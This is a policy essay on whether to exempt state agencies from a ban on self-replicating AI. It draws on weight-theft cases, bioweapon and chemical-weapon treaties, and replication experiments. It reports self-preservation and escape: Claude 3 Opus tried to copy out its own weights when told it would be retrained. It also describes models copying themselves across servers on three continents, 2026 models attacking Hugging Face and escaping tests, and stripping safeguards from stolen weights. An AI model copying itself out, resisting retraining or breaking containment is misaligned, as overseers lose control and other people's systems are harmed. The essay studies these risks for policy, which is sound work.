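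The draft standard would cut the network off from the outside world and physically limit how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabit a second, a terabyte would take about three months to get out. The speed limit works only because the file is so large, so it would not have delayed the theft of EternalBlue. The draft also leaves serious problems unsolved. Commercial AI processors lack some of the protections it requires, and new ones take years to design. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

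A state agency already vets its staff and works in secure buildings. It also has no customers, whereas RAND points out that companies usually have to keep their models available online, which makes them harder to isolate. But the NSA and the CIA had these advantages too when they lost their hacking tools. The general manager of Trenchant, the exploit supplier, copied its code from an isolated network to a portable drive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes protecting weights from the most capable attackers as "one of the hardest problems in AI security". It proposes enforcing the protection in hardware, partly because existing methods may be insufficient for national-security work.

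RAND counts one definite case in which a leading model's weights leaked irreversibly, Meta's in 2023, and arguably a second, that of the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both sets of weights leaked through people outside the company who had legitimate access, so neither case shows how well an organisation can resist a foreign intelligence service. No comparable leak from a government's AI programme is publicly known, but few governments are likely to have held frontier weights of their own for long.

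Using the system would create another way to lose it. The Chinese group Buckeye apparently had to rebuild an NSA exploit from recorded network traffic. The target of a self-replicating system wouldn't have to rebuild anything, because the system would leave a complete set of weights on every machine it infected. The agency could encrypt the weights, but the machine would have to decrypt them to run them, and the target controls the machine. An agency can hope to keep its system secret if it only stores it, but if it releases the system against a capable adversary, it should expect the adversary to get a copy.

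### Running a stolen model

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, the expensive part of making a model. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, the thief needs only suitable processors and the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal.

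A criminal group could afford to rent the processors for one copy of a one-terabyte model. The 119-gigabyte model in the Palisade Research study ran on two H100 processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and two smaller models each ran on a single older processor for $1 to $2 an hour. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13, at roughly $30 to $50 an hour. But a system that spreads by breaking into other people's machines needs every new machine to have enough processors, whereas WannaCry could use almost any unpatched office computer.

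The safeguards companies build into their models would not help much after a theft. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who have a model's weights can remove its safety constraints. A state's system might never have had any, since an agency wouldn't want its own tool to refuse an order. In the Palisade Research tests, the 119-gigabyte model refused the task in 77 of its first 124 runs.

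The weights might not be the secret part. All the models that copied themselves in those tests are publicly available, and so is the software that let them issue commands. If an agency built its system on a public model, its own contribution might be extra training, carefully tested instructions and a collection of exploits. Some of this could be as small and easy to steal as EternalBlue, and a thief could combine it with the public model. Know-how can also leak, and a later RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress concludes that they are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of staff.

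One objection is that a leak from a state programme may add little if anyone can already download a model that can copy itself. Capabilities can also spread without theft. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes how Chinese companies reproduce some abilities of American models by training on their outputs (distillation), and then tend to publish the weights.

A leak would matter more the further the state's system was ahead of what the public already had, but the lead wouldn't have to be large. WannaCry's creators benefited from the NSA's finished code even after Microsoft's patch had revealed where the flaw was. Similarly, a reliable, tested replicator could be worth stealing even if all its components were public, as long as nobody outside the programme had made them work well together.

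### What the replication tests found

AISI measures the separate skills a model would need in order to replicate. Its benchmark, RepliBench, includes tasks such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and good results on separate tasks don't show that a model could complete all of them in sequence.

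Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to test whether a model could break into a vulnerable server, copy a set of weights and the supporting software to it, and start a working copy there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent, or 29 of 36 runs. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, which are secret, so they copied the weights of a public model instead.

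Several public models copied themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave it a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the new copies continued to Finland and India without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

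The test was much easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple flaw, no working defences and login details stored where the model could find them. The researchers told the model which server to attack, and every server had suitable processors. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines with such processors that a model can reach and break into.

A successful chain is also some way from an outbreak, which grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removes it. When Air and colleagues tested the 119-gigabyte model in stages, its success rate, excluding refusals, was 19 per cent at the first server, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. At 6 per cent, a copy would have to attack about 17 equally easy servers to produce one new copy. A model with Opus 4.6's success rate would need to attack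 only one or two, so the improvement between generations matters more than the demonstration across three continents.

The newest work suggests that AI might not need expensive processors to spread. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes for Anthropic. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, but The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

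Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has some commercial interest in warnings about small models that anyone can run. The researchers also expect such a system to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would take more than seven weeks to reach the 200,000 machines that WannaCry infected within days. Defenders would have more time to react, but many owners of cheap devices never update them, and some manufacturers never issue a patch.

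### Whether defenders would be ready

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a current model needs so much storage and computing power that its covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms could change this. He also points out that copies of a weight file are identical, so a system that spreads by copying its weights does not evolve as living things do. Defenders who had one copy could therefore search other machines for the same file, at least until somebody altered it.

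Air and colleagues agree that a spreading model leaves traces, including large file transfers and unusual use of processors, but they are less confident that anyone would notice. The models in their tests moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, and companies that work with AI transfer large models all the time. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas organisations typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to the security company Mandiant. Both arguments may be right, depending on the machine, since a hospital would have reason to be suspicious if 119 gigabytes arrived overnight, but an AI company might not notice.

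Secrecy would make preparation harder. AISI's term "adaptation buffer" means the time from when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous capability to when malicious people can use it. Defenders get some of this time when companies test and announce their models, but a secret state programme gives them none unless they have guessed what it can do. The NSA apparently warned Microsoft about the flaw EternalBlue used, which let Microsoft fix it before the exploit became public, but a leaked AI system may not depend on a single flaw that someone could be warned about.

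Notice of a flaw helps only if defenders can act on it. Hindustan Times reports that PHP's developers had two months to fix the flaws that AI had found in the programming language, but several European governments still took some of their sites offline temporarily. The Vanderbilt specialist calls this close to the best case, because the people who found the flaws reported them.

Defenders can use AI as well. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in in July 2026 because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, defended open-weight models in a letter that month, arguing in part that defenders need AI comparable to the attackers'. But if the stolen system came from a programme well ahead of publicly available AI, defenders would have nothing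 comparable.

An agency could build an off switch into its AI system, like the web address that stopped WannaCry. But someone who stole the weights could try to find and remove the switch. Zhou and Freeman warn that a system spread across many small devices would have no central point where it could be shut down.

### A system that leaves by its own actions

An exploit stays where it is stored until a person copies or runs it. An AI system that can break into computers and copy itself might escape without an insider, a thief or an order. Nothing like this happened in the EternalBlue leak, and vetting staff would not prevent it. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat. Many of their measures against foreign spies would also help here, but the draft contains none designed specifically for this threat.

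In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. A few days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The Irish Times reported that two models were involved (*OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026). *AISN #78* also reports that Anthropic's models got out of internal tests and hacked companies. A model can attack other computers over a network while its weights stay where they are, so these incidents show a failure to contain the models' actions, not an escape of their weights. But an agency testing a system designed to spread would depend on containing its actions.

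The evidence that models would try to escape without being told to is weaker. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent otherwise. The researchers had set up the situation to provoke this, and AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate in its own evaluations. But a state's self-replicating system would have been trained to spread, so a mistake in the settings of a test network could be enough to let it out, even if it had no wish to escape.

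Companies disclosed the 2026 incidents fairly quickly, partly because one of the victims had already gone public. An intelligence agency would have strong reasons to keep a similar incident secret, even from the owners of infected machines.

### Five programmes over ten years

A small yearly risk of a leak adds up when several states run programmes for a long time. Suppose that five states have exempt programmes and that each has a 3 per cent chance of a leak in any year, which is lower than the crude estimate of 10 per cent based on the NSA's and CIA's losses. The chance that all five go ten years without a leak is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 78 per cent. The table below gives the ten-year chance for other assumptions.

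| Number of programmes | 1% yearly chance each | 3% yearly chance each | 10% yearly chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 2 | 18% | 46% | 88% |
| 5 | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |

The calculation treats the programmes as independent, which they might not be. Allied agencies could buy from the same supplier or rely on the same faulty security product. In the extreme case, where all five programmes leak together or not at all, the chance of a leak within ten years is 26 per cent, the same as for one programme, but a leak releases five systems at once.

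The calculation also assumes that the risk stays at 3 per cent. It would probably rise when an agency began to use its system, and might fall as security improved. The true rate is also uncertain. If the yearly rate for every programme is equally likely to be 0.5 per cent, which would make a leak unlikely, or 5.5 per cent, which would make one almost certain, the average is still 3 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak in ten years falls from 78 to about 58 per cent.

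Most leaks of hacking tools did not cause worldwide outbreaks, and the same could be true of AI leaks. If one leak in ten led to an outbreak, each programme would have a 0.3 per cent chance of causing one in any year. Over ten years, the five programmes together would have about a 14 per cent chance of causing at least one. Nobody knows whether one in ten is reasonable. The true figure would depend on how easily the stolen system could find machines to run on and how quickly defenders noticed it.

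### Custody, companies and contracts

A defender of state programmes could reply that EternalBlue leaked because the NSA guarded it badly, that the exemption played no part, and that the right remedy is therefore better security. The arithmetic gives this reply some support. If all five programmes cut their yearly chance of a leak from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, the ten-year chance of a leak would fall to 14 per cent. Closing four programmes and leaving the fifth unchanged would reduce it only to 26 per cent.

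But nobody has shown that an agency can make its security ten times better, and better storage does not protect a system that the agency has released onto other people's machines. A ban might also come with inspections and a duty to report losses, which an exempt agency would probably escape. A government could still require independent checks on an exempt agency's security, but it would then have to let outsiders into one of its most secret programmes.

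Private laboratories leak too, and both known leaks of leading models began with companies, which is a good reason not to treat states as uniquely careless. But a ban would forbid companies to build self-replicating systems for themselves, so exempt state programmes would hold most of the legal, finished ones. Companies would still have powerful general models that a thief could try to adapt. The exemption would therefore account for only part of the remaining risk, and the easier those models were to adapt, the smaller that part would be.

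It may also be hard to separate the state from the companies. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* says that governments increasingly depend on private firms for AI infrastructure and expertise, and that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with the security services on request. An exempt programme may in practice be a contract with a private firm. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department, after its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, made a deal with OpenAI that allows "any lawful use".

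If the law banned self-replicating AI for everyone except state agencies, an agency whose contract used those words could argue that replication was a lawful use, and therefore one the company had agreed to. The company and the agency might then each hold a copy of the weights, so a thief could target either one, as with Trenchant's exploits. A ban that covered contractors but exempted agencies would prevent this arrangement, though the agency would then need its own staff and computers, or a public model to build on.

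Even with a state exemption, a ban could still help by reducing the number of organisations that hold such systems. If it cut the number from ten to five, each with a 3 per cent yearly risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in ten years would fall from 95 to 78 per cent, and the expected number of leaks would fall from 3 to 1.5. The expected number is the better measure of the ban's benefit if each leak does separate damage. But later leaks add less if the first puts the system permanently into general circulation, and the benefit is then closer to the modest fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

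## Whether binding states too would help: evidence from biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibit whole classes of weapons for governments as well as private people. Both cover development and possession, which American law does not prohibit for exploits, and neither exempts armies or intelligence agencies. Their history is the best available evidence on whether removing the state exemption would stop leaks.

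### What the treaties still allow

The 1925 protocol that preceded the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Article I of the convention, in the copy hosted by the American nonprofit NTI, forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The prohibition is therefore not absolute, as the International Committee of the Red Cross notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. An army may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for example. The same spores could be used in a weapon, and the convention sets no numerical limits on quantities and has no inspectors to check what they are for.

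The Chemical Weapons Convention permits less than the Biological Weapons Convention and has more verification. It allows work for protective purposes, which the copy hosted by NACWC, India's authority for the convention, defines as those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets stricter limits for the most dangerous substances, including nerve agents such as sarin. A country may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must make them at a single small-scale facility with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres, except that one other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.

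A government that plans a new facility must describe it to the convention's secretariat at least 180 days before it opens and agree on inspection procedures before it operates. Every year the government reports how much of each chemical the facility made, used, stored and sent elsewhere, and what it expects to make next. Inspectors visit the facility and can monitor it with instruments installed there. A country may transfer the chemicals only to another member state, which may not pass them on. Even this system has a gap, because laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare anything.

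### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. The Soviet government, a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. Independent scientists could not investigate there until June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

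By then the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked from an official list of 68 dead, which the Russian government used to compensate families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, read gravestones in the part of the cemetery set aside for the victims, and studied pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. They also identified 11 survivors.

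The team then worked out where the patients had been in the first week of April. They knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. Fifty-seven of these had probably spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, with Compound 19 at its northern end. The other nine worked outside the strip, but three of them lived in it. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended classes for military reservists there, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever for the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that a cloud of spores had escaped from the compound on 2 April, and estimated that it contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of them.

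The study did not establish what the laboratory was doing, although The Scientist's article *Matthew Meselson* credits it with finding that the laboratory was developing biological weapons. The laboratory's officials said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the convention allows. The evidence for a breach comes from other sources. A Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin in 1992 as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause", and Medical Xpress (2016) describes a Soviet weapons programme that continued and grew in secret for decades after the country signed the convention. The laboratory was very probably part of that programme.

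A ban without inspections therefore did not prevent a secret programme or a leak from it. It may also have made the leak more dangerous. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. The authorities confiscated meat and warned people about sick animals, and the military took little or no part in the medical response. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, so a warning on 2 April could have let doctors give many of them antibiotics before they fell ill. Officials at the laboratory later said they knew of no escape, and perhaps nobody there noticed it in time. If someone did, a warning would have invited questions about a programme that the government could not admit to. The NSA was not breaking any such treaty, and it seems to have warned Microsoft, although possibly months late.

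We can learn little from one leak about how many programmes the convention prevented. The United States had closed its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, but other countries may have decided not to start one because of the treaty. If they did, the treaty prevented any leaks from those programmes, but a programme that was never started leaves no evidence that the treaty worked.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

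In September and October 2001 somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent to USAMRIID, the US Army's institute for defensive research on infectious diseases. USAMRIID later shared the strain with other laboratories.

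The FBI spent seven years on the case. When scientists grew spores from the letters, some colonies looked unusual, and the FBI's laboratories developed tests for four of the mutations responsible. They compared the spores with samples of the Ames strain from many laboratories. In 2007 the FBI concluded that the spores descended from a flask at USAMRIID labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher there, had created and maintained its contents. The Justice Department was preparing to seek charges when Ivins killed himself in July 2008. It closed the case in 2010, concluding that he alone had sent the letters.

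The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not explored rigorously. The review concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. It took no view on Ivins's guilt and did not assess the rest of the case against him, such as his late hours in the laboratory before the mailings, and no court ever tested the evidence.

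The case is still fairly strong evidence that material held under a defensive exemption can leak. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the Ames strain, so the spores almost certainly came from a laboratory's culture, even if the FBI picked the wrong laboratory or the wrong man. If the FBI was right, the source was a lawful military programme to protect people from anthrax, and the leaker was one of its own scientists, so limits on the purpose of the work would not have stopped him.

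Limits on quantity might not have helped either. The one-tonne limit works for sarin, which does not reproduce, but anthrax can be grown from a small sample. The National Research Council found that the flask could not have been the direct source of the powder, so somebody would have had to take a little of its contents and grow more. As with software, a thief could do this and leave the original almost untouched.

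### The chemical stockpiles and Syria

The best evidence in favour of binding states comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, has 193 member states. On 7 July 2023 it confirmed that they had irreversibly destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes in total (OPCW, 2023). The American part of the work took over 30 years, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Because destroyed weapons cannot be stolen, the convention permanently removed a very large source of possible leaks.

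The inspectors verified what governments had declared, but governments did not always declare everything they had. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed. But the government of Bashar al-Assad had hidden a production facility, two storage sites and munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and in 2023 the OPCW said it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete.

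Inspectors suspected that Syria had undeclared chemical weapons but did not find them while Assad was in power. In May 2026, about 17 months after his fall, inspectors working with the new government found dozens of undeclared munitions (Guldogan, 2026, *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration were still unresolved. More than 100 sites may have been involved with chemical weapons in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW's head has said that securing whatever remains is urgent, partly because someone else might get hold of it.

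Inspection worked well where governments cooperated, and even where one did not, it gave other countries early and well-founded reasons to distrust that government. The Biological Weapons Convention never gave them such reasons about the Soviet programme.

### A limited exemption for AI

A ban on self-replicating AI could bind states and still permit defensive research, as the biological and chemical weapons conventions do. A government could build such a system to learn how to detect and stop it, but could not release it onto other people's computers. The Chinese group Buckeye apparently got its NSA exploit by recording an attack, which this restriction would have prevented. An intelligence agency would have to give up everything it had hoped to learn by using the system. The restriction would not stop an insider from leaking the system, so the exemption for defensive research would need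 further conditions.

One rule would allow the systems to exist only at declared sites. The NSA's hacking unit worked in five states, and at least two people who worked with it took classified material home. A site rule would not have physically stopped them, but it would have made any copy elsewhere a violation, regardless of who had authorised it. It would also have given auditors a short list of places to check, though foreign spies would value that list too. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to provide precise locations and detailed diagrams, and a government might reasonably refuse to give that much detail about a building full of model weights unless the recipients could keep it secret.

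A treaty could reduce the number of people able to leak by limiting each country to one site with a small staff. Counting copies would be pointless because they are so easy to make. By the time of the Shadow Brokers' leak, hundreds of people were in a position to take the NSA's tools, and the CIA kept a separate collection with its own weaknesses. A cap on sites would have left fewer people with access and only one collection to protect, but a single theft could then have taken everything. Researchers at rival laboratories would also no longer be able to check one another's work, and allies might have to share a site that neither fully controlled.

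The NSA and the CIA also judged their own security, a weakness that outside inspection addresses. The CIA's inquiry found shared passwords and poor controls on removable drives only after WikiLeaks had published the files. An inspector with a checklist could have found both quickly. The VEP, the American review of secret flaws, does not cover how agencies guard their tools. But every inspector is another person who could leak, and foreign inspectors may report to their own intelligence services. Inspectors could limit that danger by examining locks, logs and staff procedures without seeing the system's code, but they would then have to trust the agency about what the code does.

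Setting security standards before work begins would give the inspectors something to measure the site against. Under an external standard, the NSA's unit would have needed permission to replace its safes with filing cabinets. The chemical weapons treaty is a poor model because it leaves safety to each country's own standards. The draft standard for Security Level 5, which aims to stop the most capable states, is much stricter, but AI companies probably cannot meet it yet. If the exemption required that level, governments might have to postpone their research for years, while criminals and careless companies would go ahead with theirs.

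A duty to report losses would have mattered most between August 2016 and March 2017. The NSA recognised the Shadow Brokers' first sample at once but may not have warned Microsoft until early 2017. If a rule had required a warning within days of the first sample, customers could have had the patch well before the exploit became public. But such a warning also shows the thief which files are worth using quickly, and it may expose operations in progress. It also depends on someone noticing the theft. Under the chemical treaty's yearly accounts, a loss in January might not appear until the end of March the following year, and a copied file would never appear, because nothing is missing. An AI site would therefore have to treat unexplained access as a loss and report it.

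The Soviet case suggests that a treaty could add to this duty a promise of lighter consequences for a state that promptly reports a leak, even if the report reveals a violation. This would reward some cheating, but a state that expects the full penalty has a strong reason to lie about the cause, as the Soviet Union did when it blamed contaminated meat.

The last condition is to prepare countermeasures before building the system. If the NSA had been required to arrange a patch before using EternalBlue, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable to WannaCry, but the exploit would have been almost useless to the agency. The condition would therefore make such exploits impractical for spying but would hardly burden defensive research, which aims to produce countermeasures anyway. An agency's objection to it would be some evidence that the agency wanted the system for something other than defense.

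For AI, the preparations could include fixing the flaws that the system uses to break in, giving network operators a way to recognise its files, and agreeing with cloud companies how to shut down infected machines. A thief could defeat some of these measures by modifying the system. Researchers may also be unable to design defences against a system that does not yet exist, so they would probably have to start with a weak version, build defences against it, and only then make it more capable.

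None of the conditions fully protects against a trusted scientist who decides to do harm. Requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens the files would make that harder, but it would also slow down all the work.

### What inspectors could check

Sarin weapons require precursor chemicals, mixing equipment and a means of delivery. Inspectors in Syria could still find bombs and raw ingredients 12 years after the government should have declared them. A self-replicating system might be a file of about a hundred gigabytes, which would fit on a small portable drive, and an official could delete it before inspectors arrived.

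Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with a different problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors have to confirm both that what a state declares about its computing is true and that it has no undeclared data centres. The paper describes six largely independent ways of doing this. The table below lists them, with a judgement on how each would work against a replicating system that runs on one or two chips.

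| Method | How it works | Value against a small system |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a record of its work | Some, if nearly all suitable chips have them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides trust copy the data passing between chips | Little, since few chips need to communicate |
| Sensors | Power use and similar readings reveal undeclared work | Little, since a small job hardly changes the total |
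| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Some, but few people may know |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare what staff tell them | Some, if they know whom to ask |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Some, but other states may not accept the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in these methods for large projects. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and until the tools improve, violators could probably fool inspectors. The methods that rely on people need much less preparation, but their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A small programme needs few participants, so it is hard to detect with either kind of method. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can expose secrets and concentrate power.

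Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspecting data centres in person can often replace tools that are not yet feasible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limited inspections, in which inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check a random selection of chips for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. This would protect trade secrets but miss a replicating system on a few machines in a military basement. States may resist even these inspections. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms-control agreements during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead.

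At a declared site, inspectors could confirm that the network has no outside connection, read the access logs, and try to smuggle out a harmless test file. They could also record each weight file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If an unmodified copy later turned up on a victim's computer, the fingerprint would show where it had come from. Inspectors could judge how well the agency protects its system, but they couldn't rule out copies elsewhere.

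Undeclared programmes are the harder problem, although large ones would be easier to find. A system far ahead of publicly available AI would do the most additional harm if it leaked, and training one would probably take a lot of computing power. Monitoring big data centres might therefore catch some of the programmes that matter most, but it would miss those that only adapted an existing model.

For those programmes a treaty would have to rely on insiders, foreign intelligence and the right to visit a suspected site. American agencies suspected the laboratory at Sverdlovsk years before anyone could investigate, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no way to demand entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state request a short-notice inspection of another. An AI treaty could copy that rule, but a government with a day's warning could move or erase a model's weights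 far more easily than it could move or destroy a tonne of sarin. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding people who had worked on the model.
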